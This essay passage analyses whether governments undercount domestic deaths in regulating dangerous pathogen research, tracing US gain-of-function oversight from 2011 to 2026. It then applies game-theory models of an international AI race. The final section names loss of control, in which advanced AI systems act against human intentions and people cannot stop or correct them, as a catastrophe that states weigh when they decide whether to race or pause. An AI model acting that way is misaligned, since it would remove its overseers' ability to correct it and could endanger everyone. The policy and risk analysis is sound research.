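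That suggests undercounting but doesn't prove it. Laboratories have reasons not to report mistakes, and serious accidents are rare, so good data might have been hard to collect however much the government spent. The government also wasn't wholly indifferent, since it paused funding for this kind of research in 2014 while it looked for answers.

If officials do undercount deaths at home, the effect on other countries is large. In the earlier laboratory example, which uses invented values, a regulator that fully counts harm at home, where 4 per cent of the victims live, spends $37 million a year on safety and accepts a 25-in-a-million chance of a pandemic. If it counts only a tenth of that harm, it spends $14 million and accepts a 250-in-a-million chance. Correcting the undercount would cost $23 million a year and save the country's own citizens $90 million. People abroad would gain about $2.2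 billion, roughly nine times what they would gain if the country then adopted the best standard for the world.

### Why a government might undercount deaths at home

Laboratories pay for safety but not for most of the harm an accident would do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that many countries designed their safety rules mainly to protect laboratory workers. That made sense when most infections spread no further than the worker, but such rules can fail to account for a small chance of a catastrophe outside the laboratory. A government that relies on them may never ask how many members of the public an experiment could kill.

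Often the agency that funds research also oversees it. NIH paid for Fouchier's work, ran the grant programmes under review and commissioned the assessment of their risks. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that people with no stake in the outcome should direct such an assessment, as in the peer review of a scientific paper. But even an independent assessor depends on the scientists for information. Gryphon interviewed only researchers about some working practices, because nobody else knew the details. This is a reason for caution about Gryphon's results, but it doesn't show that they were biased, and some were unwelcome to supporters of the research.

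Short terms of office weaken a politician's reasons to reduce pandemic risk. If 14 laboratories each had a yearly chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic, the chance of one during a four-year term would be between about 0.6 and 6 per cent. A president who eliminated that risk would annoy the scientists immediately and would probably have no visible success to show voters. Shulman and Thornley note that politicians and regulators have little incentive to campaign for such measures, since most of the public doesn't know about the risks. Citizens have little incentive either, because each would bear much of the cost and get only a tiny part of the benefit.

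People also find it hard to think clearly about rare disasters. Klotz complains that a long expected wait between pandemics makes research look safe. On his lower estimate, ten laboratories working for ten years have only a 1.8-in-100,000 chance of starting a pandemic, which most people would ignore. If the pandemic would kill 90 million people, that chance amounts to about 1,640 deaths on average.

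These causes could all operate in a country whose leaders value their citizens' lives. The United States spent little to prepare for a pandemic before COVID-19, but spent trillions of dollars in response after people had started dying. This suggests that officials value American lives but neglect deaths that are only probable.

### Making laboratories pay for the risk

Under the pricing scheme that Farquhar and colleagues propose, scientists would still judge a project's merits, but they would weigh them against a cost that includes the expected harm. If a project needed $500,000 for the work and $9 million for the risk, they would approve it only if they thought it better than 19 safe projects at $500,000 each, taken together. The researchers could lower the cost by using a safer method.

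Because laboratories would pay a cost they now avoid, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the government could raise the total research budget to compensate. Public money would then move from one part of the government to another. The charge would still serve its purpose of making risky projects less attractive than safe ones.

The model for the insurance version is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made private nuclear plants in the United States liable for accidents even without negligence and required them to buy insurance. But the Act also limits what plant owners have to pay, which can encourage them to take too much risk. The owners must jointly cover more than $10 billion beyond their individual policies, but they don't have to set the money aside in advance, so a large accident would impose costs on the whole industry at once.

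A liability limit would matter even more for pandemics. If a laboratory's liability stopped at $10 billion and its yearly chance of causing a pandemic were 1 in 10,000, a fair premium would be $1 million. The expected harm to Americans would be about $900 million, even if the pandemic were as mild as the one described earlier. The premium would still triple the cost of a typical grant, which might change a scientist's plans, but it would reflect only about a thousandth of the expected harm at home.

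Farquhar and colleagues expect insurers to estimate the risk honestly because they lose money if they set premiums too low. This incentive works well for car insurance, where claims arrive every day. An insurer that badly underpriced pandemic risk would probably collect premiums for decades before discovering its mistake, and laboratories would choose the most optimistic insurer. Farquhar and colleagues think insurers know about this danger and would price accordingly, but they concede that the market would be small and that a government might have to pay for the risk models.

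Insurance could also discourage laboratories from reporting accidents if reports raised their premiums. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases, but insurers would then have to ignore some of their best evidence. Deliberate misuse is also a problem, because a court would struggle to decide which laboratory was responsible if a terrorist used a published result. Gryphon thought governments should give deliberate acts as much consideration as accidents.

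A government charge doesn't require proof of who caused a disaster, and it can cover deliberate misuse and harm above any insurance limit. But the government would have to choose an estimate of the risk. The charge for American deaths would be at least $1 billion a year for each laboratory under Lipsitch and Inglesby's numbers, which amounts to a ban, but less than $26,000 under Fouchier's, which would change nobody's plans. Scientists and their critics would therefore have a strong incentive to lobby the assessors, who, unlike an insurer, would lose no money if their estimate was wrong.

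## What United States oversight of pathogen research shows, 2011 to 2026

The United States government has issued or replaced rules on dangerous pathogen research about eight times since the ferret experiments became public in 2011. The country's share of the world's population stayed at a little over 4 per cent throughout, so its share of a pandemic's deaths cannot explain the timing of these changes. Officials may have learned something new about the risk, been embarrassed by an accident, or wanted to blame an opponent. If they gave full weight to American deaths, one would expect new rules to follow new evidence about how likely accidents are, and to cover any laboratory whose accident could reach Americans.

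### From the ferret papers to the funding pause

Officials first worried about terrorists. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the panel that reviewed the two H5N1 papers, asked the researchers to omit details that would help someone repeat the work. In March 2012, after the researchers had revised the papers and explained that the viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many had assumed, the board changed its mind and backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. It also stressed that preparing for influenza depends on countries sharing information. A government that cared only about Americans could accept that argument, because it relies on other countries to warn it of new strains.

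The next rules had the same focus. *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) describes them as a direct response to the H5N1 controversy. They set new conditions for federal funding of work on H5N1 and 14 other agents. Influenza researchers had voluntarily stopped the disputed experiments during the controversy and resumed them in January 2013 (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). A policy for universities followed in September 2014. Francis Collins, then NIH director, said it would preserve the benefits of research while "minimizing the risk of misuse" (The Scientist, *Dangerous Research Regs Released*).

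By then, accidents in the government's own laboratories had drawn attention to a different danger. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, because a laboratory had failed to kill the bacteria before passing them on. In July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus, and some of the virus was still alive. The CDC also admitted sending another laboratory a mild influenza strain contaminated with H5N1. Its staff had known of the contamination for about six weeks before telling senior managers.

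In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS, citing accidents at federal laboratories. It asked scientists with other funding to pause voluntarily. The decision halted 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them resume.

The pause is fairly good evidence that harm at home influences American officials, since it cost American scientists grants and brought no diplomatic gain. But the accidents involved no enhanced pathogen, made nobody ill and taught officials little about how often laboratory workers make mistakes. The infection records that Lipsitch and Inglesby used in their risk estimate had been public since 2012. A regulator who gave full weight to American deaths could have acted on them two years before the pause.

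### Three reviews in five years

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted a framework for reviewing experiments before it funded them. NIH had to send a departmental panel any proposal that it expected to create or use a potential pandemic pathogen that scientists had made more transmissible or more harmful. The framework exempted surveillance and vaccine development. Its criteria referred to risks and benefits to society in general, without singling out Americans.

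By January 2023 the panel had reviewed three projects. Two were influenza projects from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups, which the department approved without announcing it. *Science* revealed the approvals in February 2019.

So few reviews could mean that scientists proposed almost no dangerous work, or that NIH seldom referred it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in a January 2023 report on the framework that HHS had never explained when an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to produce an enhanced pathogen, so officials could interpret the test differently from one grant to the next. NIH halted 21 projects in 2014, referred three over the five years after the pause and halted about 40 in 2025 under a broader definition. The amount of dangerous research probably changed much less than these counts did, which suggests that the counts depended more on the definition than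 on the research itself.

GAO had found a more basic gap in 2009 and again in 2013, when it reported that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. This is hard to explain if the government was giving full weight to American lives. A national register would have cost little compared with a pandemic and required no other country's agreement. It would also have benefited foreigners, but the benefit to Americans was enough to justify it.

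### Paying for research in Wuhan

In June 2014, four months before the pause, NIH began funding a project on bat coronaviruses through EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology over five years. The team wanted to learn which bat viruses might infect people, and southern China was a sensible place to look because bats there carry viruses related to SARS.

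During the pause, NIH reviewed the project and decided that the pause did not cover it. It told the researchers to stop and report if a modified virus grew much better than the original. NIH later also exempted the work from the 2017 framework, on the grounds that nobody had shown that these bat viruses infect humans. In one experiment, a modified virus made mice sicker than the original did. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The known viruses from the project were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have become it, so the grant does not show where the pandemic came from.

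The HHS inspector general audited three NIH awards to EcoHealth, totaling about $8 million, and reported in January 2023 that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively. One progress report arrived almost two years late, and NIH had not followed up in time. When NIH eventually asked for laboratory notebooks from Wuhan, EcoHealth could not obtain them.

Distance had reduced American control much more than it reduced American risk. In the earlier example of a hundred escapes, 99 kill one local person each and one kills ten million people worldwide, 4 per cent of them American. About 400,100 Americans die if all the laboratories are in the United States, and about 400,000 if they are all abroad. Moving the work abroad prevents about one American death in 4,000, and supervision slightly worse than at home would cancel that gain.

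This leaves out the time other countries gain to prepare when an outbreak begins abroad, and the chance that it never reaches them. But the United States had several weeks' notice of COVID-19 and still lost about 1.2 million people by the end of 2023. A funder that cared only about Americans would therefore have wanted to supervise a Chinese laboratory about as closely as one in Maryland. If it could not, it had a strong reason to fund only domestic work, unless it thought the Chinese work was very safe or its warning of new viruses was worth the risk.

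The United States withdrew funding in stages. NIH terminated the grant in April 2020, a week after a reporter asked President Trump about it, and the inspector general later found that NIH had not followed the proper procedure. In December 2022 Congress barred HHS from funding work on potential pandemic pathogens in "countries of concern". In 2023 HHS banned the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years. NIH has also changed how it funds work in other countries. Each foreign project gets its own linked award, with a named scientist in charge, under a structure that Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, dates to September 2025. That should reduce the risk that NIH loses track of a laboratory because an intermediary holds the grant.

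### Do bans move research elsewhere?

A funding ban can make the world less safe if the research moves to riskier laboratories. Suppose a fraction d of the banned projects moves to other countries, where each is k times as risky. The total risk from these projects is then dk times what it was. If a third of the projects move to laboratories that are four times as risky, the ban raises the risk by a third, and the country that imposed it also loses the research.

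Nobody has measured d or k. The Wuhan institute kept working on bat coronaviruses after the American money stopped, and in February 2025 its researchers and others reported a newly found one that could enter human cells. The ban did not end the research, but this isn't displacement, because the institute was already doing the work and relied mainly on Chinese funding. The American grant provided about $120,000 a year, a small part of the institute's budget. Ending it also ended the only contract that gave American officials a claim to see the institute's records, though the claim had been of little practical use because they never got the notebooks.

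The amount of work that would leave American laboratories is probably limited too. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes the agency as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, and few other funders could replace it quickly. Scientists who moved would also have to leave their staff and equipment behind. A ban by a smaller funder would be easier to get around.

### The 2024 rules and the 2025 order

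COVID-19 and concern about the Wuhan studies led to the next revision, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The Biden administration's May 2024 policy required special review for more experiments but was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Lipsitch gave it an A minus in Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but complained that the public would still not learn much about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University who has warned against blocking useful virus research, was also fairly positive but thought the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

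The timing fits a government that responds to harm at home after it has happened. More than a million Americans had died, and officials took the possibility of a laboratory origin more seriously than before. The reform still came more than four years after the pandemic began, and institutions had another year to prepare.

The new rules never took full effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before they were due to apply, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* summarizes the order as pausing research that could make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous to American citizens. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. In it, Trump also blamed the Biden administration for weak oversight and for funding research in China, although NIH had also funded the Wuhan project during his first term.

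NIH carried out the order in June through its *Implementation Update* (2025), a notice on terminating or suspending projects. Grant holders had less than two weeks, until 30 June, to report any work that met the new definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a *Science* story translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually think it could cause a dangerous new pandemic. Some of the other projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves.

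Tuberculosis kills about 1.2 million people a year, fewer than a thousand of them in the United States. If the benefits of tuberculosis research are distributed in the same way, Americans receive less than 0.1 per cent of them, while much of the harm from an accident in an American laboratory would probably stay in the country. Under the earlier permit rule, a regulator that counts only its own citizens would refuse such work too often. The suspensions fit that prediction, but a simpler explanation is that the order covered experiments that make a pathogen resistant to treatment, and drug resistance is a central problem in tuberculosis research.

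The replacement policy was due in early September 2025. When it had not appeared by mid-September, Reason (2025) reported that people who wanted stricter rules were frustrated. One was Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until the agency let him go in August. The policy came out more than ten months late.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

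The US Government policy, dated 20 July 2026 and released eight days later, bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF). An experiment falls into this category if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". In general terms, the outcomes are:

1. a biological agent with more harmful effects
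2. weaker protection from immunity or vaccines
3. resistance to treatment, or a better chance of escaping detection
4. greater stability or easier spread
5. a change in the hosts or tissues that the agent infects
6. a host population that is more susceptible to it
7. the creation or return of an eradicated or extinct agent.

The first outcome includes mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. The new policy extends the sixth outcome to animals and plants, whereas the 2025 order, as reproduced in NIH's *Implementation Update*, referred only to human hosts. Computer-only research remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, but a government group will monitor how artificial intelligence affects the life sciences.

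Scientists must decide whether a proposal is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research or might become so. If it might, a review panel at their institution assesses the risks and benefits, and the proposal goes to a new independent review body. That body checks that the work will not become DGOF and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. It must publish its members' names and an annual report. In a declared emergency, or for work critical to national security, agency heads can ask for a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days.

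An independent body addresses one weakness of the earlier system, in which agencies reviewed research they wanted to fund. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote that agencies would no longer assess their own work, according to the translated *Science* story. But the funding agencies set up the new body, and it reviews a proposal only after a scientist or an agency has flagged it. The 2017 framework also relied on referral, and GAO found that HHS had not made the criteria for referral clear. Each year the body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have declared safe, which would help if it used that power, but the policy does not set a minimum.

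A scientist who unexpectedly produces a prohibited result must stop the work and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current grants and be barred from federal life-sciences funding for up to five years, and their employer may also be held responsible. Grant agreements must also state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay. That wording lets the government use the False Claims Act to recover three times its losses from fraud.

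However, a laboratory faces these penalties for breaking the rules, whatever harm results. A laboratory that complied fully and still caused a pandemic would face no penalty under the policy. The penalties therefore differ from the charge on risk that Farquhar and colleagues proposed.

### Private money

The prohibition covers only federal funding. A university that receives federal life-sciences money must check all its research, including privately funded projects, and report any DGOF once a year. The policy "strongly encourages" the university to prevent privately funded DGOF but does not forbid it. A company with no federal money does not have to report DGOF, although this might harm its chances of getting a grant later.

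An accident would kill the same number of Americans no matter who had paid for the experiment. In 2022 scientists at Boston University tested a modified COVID-19 virus in mice. The university said it did not have to tell NIH beforehand because it had paid for the experiment itself, but NIH officials thought they should have been told. The new policy would require a university that pays for such an experiment itself to report it, but would still allow the work.

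Officials attribute the gap to the limits of their power. They can attach conditions to grants without Congress, but stopping all such research would take new legislation, according to a footnote in the policy. A working group will consider what to propose. The gap is smaller than the policy alone would suggest, because the Select Agent Regulations already apply to private laboratories that hold listed pathogens. Still, Congress has had since 2011 to close it. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced a bill for independent review, but it also concerns federally funded research. If legislators gave full weight to American deaths, it is hard to see why they would let this protection depend on who funds the research.

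### Whose harm the policy counts

Officials justified the ban mainly by citing the danger to the United States. The policy describes DGOF as a threat to national security that could "significantly endanger Americans." *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026) also refers to American lives. HHS called the policy an "America First approach" in a joint statement with the Department of Education.

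Officials also write in the policy that some research should not take place anywhere "in any circumstance", and they encourage all countries to stop DGOF, whoever funds it. HHS invited other governments to join the effort and said this would make the world safer.

One would expect a government that weighs everyone's interests to call for a worldwide halt, but a purely selfish government would do so too. An accident in a foreign laboratory could kill Americans, while most of the laboratory's jobs and prestige go to other countries, so a selfish government would ask others to stop even if it continued its own research. The American ban goes further because it also binds American scientists. But officials offered nothing to countries that would lose research by complying, and the United States had left the World Health Organization in January 2026, giving up one place to seek an agreement.

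The definition of "significant negative societal consequences" covers serious damage to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment, and does not mention nationality. Its examples include trade losses for a farm product and a rise in hospital admissions large enough to impair a health system. Such harm could fall almost entirely on one country. The 2017 framework, by contrast, concerned only pathogens that could spread widely and uncontrollably, for which the American share of the deaths would be small. So the government has extended its rules towards accidents that would mostly harm Americans. That fits a focus on harm at home, though officials may simply have wanted a definition that would be hard to evade.

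The policy is less specific about how likely the harm has to be. An experiment has the "potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. This is a reasonable test for how an experiment will change a pathogen. But if reviewers also applied it to the chance of a pandemic, they could dismiss almost every case, because even Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate is one pandemic per thousand laboratory-years. The policy doesn't require an estimate of expected deaths, at home or abroad.

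### Critics and defenders

Lipsitch had cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He was less sure about the resulting policy, saying that its possible implementations "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (*Science*, quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). One reason is that, under a footnote, reviewers are to weigh possible medical benefits against harm when they decide whether something counts as DGOF. A lenient reviewer could decide that a dangerous experiment has enough benefits not to count, while a strict one could apply the seven outcomes to a lot of ordinary microbiology.

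Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. She points out that scientists often do an experiment because they cannot predict the result. In her view, the administration is in effect betting that no serious epidemic will come while it is in office. If she is right, the policy undercounts American deaths in a different way, by giving too little weight to the people the research might save.

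The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but objects that the policy's broad categories would "impede our ability as a nation" to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy was a step towards bringing the rest of the world up to American standards. In the United States, he preferred investment in safe buildings and training to a ban. Infectious-disease experts in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) also worried about the country's preparedness.

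Segal's preference makes sense for valuable research that better precautions could make safe. It makes less sense for an experiment with little benefit, or one so dangerous that no affordable laboratory could contain it. Choosing between the two remedies requires estimates of both risk and benefit, which the government still lacks. NIH is also working on safety. In August 2026 it proposed extending its biosafety rules, which focus on genetically modified material, to all biohazards. Comments closed on 19 October.

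In a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Bhattacharya defends the policy by arguing that some research is too risky to do, that everyone in biomedical research should watch for risks, and that scientists and funders should answer for how they assess those risks. According to the US Government's official summary, the policy targets research whose benefits do not match its risks to society, and is not intended to impede basic research.

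Both sides argue mainly about Americans. The administration emphasises Americans who might die in an accident, and ASM emphasises the nation's ability to fight disease. Neither side says much about people abroad, who would make up most of the victims of a pandemic and most of the patients helped by tuberculosis research.

### The autumn deadlines

Counting from 20 July, agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create the review body and until 17 November to publish a list of foreign entities of concern and give research institutions guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review panels. The deadline for guidance is unclear, because one part of the policy gives agencies 120 days and another gives 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter limit.

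There is little public evidence on whether agencies met the autumn dates. In its list, whose latest entry is from 16 November, Harvard Medical School still advised researchers to watch for guidance and described the suspended projects as paused. It did not mention the review body, although the deadline had passed a month earlier. This suggests a delay but does not prove one, and the guidance was not due until the following day. NIH can issue guidance promptly when it is ready, as it did on 13 November, when it published instructions for a separate policy on screening orders of synthetic DNA.

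NIH said in July that the suspended projects could go ahead only once the guidance and the review body were in place, so some tuberculosis researchers have waited well over a year for a decision. A government that wanted to protect its citizens both from dangerous experiments and from the diseases those experiments might help to treat would have two reasons to end the delay.

### Party politics and rivalry with China

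Harm at home explains the 2014 pause reasonably well and helps explain why the rules became stricter after COVID-19. It does not explain the three reviews in five years, the lack of a laboratory count or the poor supervision in Wuhan. Because those failures left Americans exposed to risks that their own government could have reduced, often at low cost, they are better evidence of neglect at home than of indifference to foreigners.

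Political explanations fit some of the recent steps equally well. The day after the 2026 policy came out, a Republican-led Senate committee questioned Anthony Fauci, who had led the NIH institute that funded the Wuhan project, about his handling of COVID-19. The Associated Press' *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026) reports that he repeatedly invoked his right not to testify against himself. A ban on gain-of-function research let the administration blame his agency for past decisions while promising to protect the public.

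Partisanship cannot explain the whole record, though. A Democratic administration paused the research in 2014, and another tightened the rules in 2024. The first Trump administration lifted the pause, and the second, after the pandemic, imposed the ban. That reversal under the same president suggests that the pandemic deaths, or people's beliefs about what caused them, had some influence on policy.

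Rivalry with China better explains parts of the rules on research abroad. The policy bars federal money for all life-sciences research in countries of concern, including work on cancer or plant growth that could never start an outbreak. NIH expected in its 2025 notice that some gain-of-function funding would resume in countries that posed no threat, according to the Washington Examiner, though a virus that escaped in a friendly country would be just as dangerous to Americans. Officials can argue that hostile governments are less likely to admit inspectors or hand over records, and the missing notebooks from Wuhan support that claim. This justifies strict limits on pathogen research in China, but not a ban on funding other life-sciences research there.

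Future decisions could help distinguish these motives. If officials mainly want to prevent American deaths, they are likely to press Congress for a law on private laboratories and give the review body enough staff to audit proposals that scientists have declared safe. Neither step would do much to hurt China or embarrass political opponents.

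## Does shared danger restrain countries that compete to build advanced AI?

A laboratory pandemic would kill the regulating country's own citizens, so even a selfish government has a reason to take care. The same reason applies to loss of control, the accident that many people fear most from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). In a loss of control, advanced AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that this could endanger human survival, and the country that built the system would be in as much danger as any other.

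A government might build advanced AI even if a catastrophe would also harm its own country. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think the first country to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could dominate the rest. A government that believed this might also expect a rival to go ahead regardless. If it held back, its country would then lose its independence and still suffer the catastrophe.

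The earlier permit rule, which compared benefits with expected harm at home, was based on the assumption that refusing a project removed its risk. But a rival may deploy an equally risky system even if the country holds back. If the probability of this is q, restraint averts only a fraction 1 − q of the expected home harm. Suppose the system has a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone in a country of 340 million people, an expected loss of 51 million lives. If the rival is certain to hold back too, restraint averts that entire loss. If q is 90 per cent, restraint saves about 5 million expected lives, which is still an enormous number, but the government has to weigh it against the danger of being dominated.

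This effect is separate from ignoring foreign deaths. Even a government that counted every death in the world equally would correctly find, at the same q of 90 per cent, that its restraint averted only a tenth of the harm. But its rival can reason the same way. The two effects also multiply, so if 4 per cent of the victims were American and the United States counted only them, its restraint would seem to avert just 0.4 per cent of the total harm.

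### A dilemma or a problem of trust

Much of the work on AI races builds on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams skimp on safety to finish first. People who favour racing often see the contest between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give illustrative payoffs for that view and for their own. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of thinking.)

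| | Neither races | Only one races | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| View of those who favour racing | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view | 3 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

They lower the payoff when both race because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They lower the lone racer's payoff because a rival could steal the model or sabotage the project, so the lead may not let the racer dominate anyone. Only the order of the payoffs matters. On their view, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races.

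*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman likewise call the race a trust dilemma. They argue that racing makes both a great-power war and a loss of control more likely, so rational states should restrain themselves together. A RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon connects the two views. In that model, as Tan (2026) summarises it in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

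### When a state would choose to pause

Roussel and colleagues work out how bad a loss of control must be before self-interest favours a pause. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that pauses can still win, and because it takes every precaution, its system is then certain to be safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but its system has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control. That figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, and nobody has measured the real risk.

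Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. A loss of control costs both states C, whoever caused it. A state's expected payoff is

p[a − (1 − a)C] + (1 − p)[a′(1 − W) − (1 − a′)C]

Here p is a state's probability of winning, a is the chance that its own system would be safe, and a′ is the chance that its rival's would be. The chance of a safe system is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

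Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so W is 1. The model's measure of technological uncertainty, σ, is set at 0.2. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 2.1, which raises the probability of winning from 50 to 68 per cent. The payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State pauses | 0.500 | 0.321 − 0.102C |
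| State races | 0.577 − 0.102C | 0.425 − 0.150C |

If the rival pauses, the state does better to pause when 0.500 is greater than 0.577 − 0.102C, which requires C to exceed about 0.76. If the rival races, C must exceed about 2.2. For other cases, let r be the risk from racing (0.15 here), let z be r/σ, and let p be the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The state pauses alongside a rival that pauses if

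C > W(1 − e^(−z))(1 − p)/r − 1

and pauses even against a rival that races if

C > (1 − r)W(e^z − 1)(1 − p)/r − 1

When W is 1, a country that loses the race safely gets nothing, so C measures how much worse a loss of control would be than a safe defeat. A government that thought foreign domination almost as bad as extinction would have a C near zero and would race. If it thought the gap between defeat and extinction was three times the gap between victory and defeat, C would be 3 and it would pause alone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model cannot represent the second government, because in that model a catastrophe is never worse than total defeat.

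The model has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In the example, both states race if C is below 0.76, although both would do better if neither did ("Preemption"). Between 0.76 and 2.2, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races otherwise ("Trust"). Above 2.2, both pause without needing to trust each other ("Safe Harmony").

The fourth world, "Subversion", arises only between unequal states. Suppose the stronger state has a 73 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. The formulas imply that once C exceeds 0.70, it pauses whatever its rival does, because it gives up little by being cautious. The weaker state keeps racing until C reaches 1.57, since racing against a cautious rival raises its chance of winning from 27 to 44 per cent. Between these two values of C, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one takes advantage by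 racing.

The thresholds depend heavily on the other assumptions. If the winner's advantage were 0.7 instead of 1, each of two equal states would pause alongside the other at a C of 0.23 and alone at 1.2, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about whether winning would bring domination matter a good deal. If σ were 0.1, a small burst of speed would more reliably decide the race, the thresholds would rise to 1.6 and 8.9, and few governments would pause alone.

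Roussel and colleagues think that conditions favour a moratorium only to a limited extent so far, but that perceptions of the danger are rising. They cite a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity. The poll shows that people are worried, but C depends on whether they would rather lose to China than run the risk, which the poll doesn't show.

### Why a larger catastrophe might not slow the race

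Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In a draft dated May 2026, two countries are already racing, and each must decide when to deploy. Let V be the value of the system to the country that deploys first, let I be the cost of building it, and let a again be the chance that it is safe. If it is unsafe, each country suffers home harm H. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

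deploying first: aV − (1 − a)H − I

being second: −(1 − a)H

A country prefers to go first once V exceeds I/a. The catastrophe appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so its size doesn't affect the timing. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose the system costs $1 trillion and has an 85 per cent chance of being safe, and that a loss of control would cost each country $10 trillion. A country would deploy once the system was worth $1.2 trillion, although it would lose money on average unless the system was worth at least $2.9 trillion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Greater harm would widen this region without delaying deployment. If the harm were $100 trillion, the country would still deploy at $1.2 trillion but would lose money on average at any value below $19 trillion.

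Ignoring harm to foreigners is a separate error in this model. Each country counts only its own loss, H, but the two together lose 2H, so a country that waited until deployment was worth the risk to itself would still deploy too early. With a harm of $10 trillion each, deployment would be worthwhile for the pair only above $4.7 trillion. Tan leaves out all other countries. If deaths were spread by population, the world's loss would be about 25 times America's and 6 times China's.

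Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect peace to continue, so the damage from a nuclear war counts only against striking, and greater damage makes a strike less attractive. In the model of AI competition, a country that waits is still exposed to its rival's system.

The harm can even speed up the race if each side thinks its own system would be safer. If a country thinks its own system has an 85 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 per cent chance, going first reduces its expected harm by 5 per cent of H. In the example, where H is $10 trillion, this "saviour premium" is $0.5 trillion and halves the value at which the country deploys. Both countries could believe their own system is safer, but they could not both be right. A country that thought its rival was more careful would have the opposite incentive.

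### What separates the two models

Tan assumes in effect that q is 1. The country compares going first with going second, and its rival deploys an equally risky system if it waits. Suppose instead that the rival deploys only with probability q, and that nothing happens if neither country does. The country then deploys if

V > [I + (1 − q)(1 − a)H]/a

With the same cost and chance of safety, the system would have to be worth at least the following amounts.

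| Chance that the rival deploys anyway (q) | Harm of $10 trillion to each country | Harm of $100 trillion to each country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $1.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 90% | $1.4 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| 50% | $2.1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| 0% | $2.9 trillion | $19 trillion |

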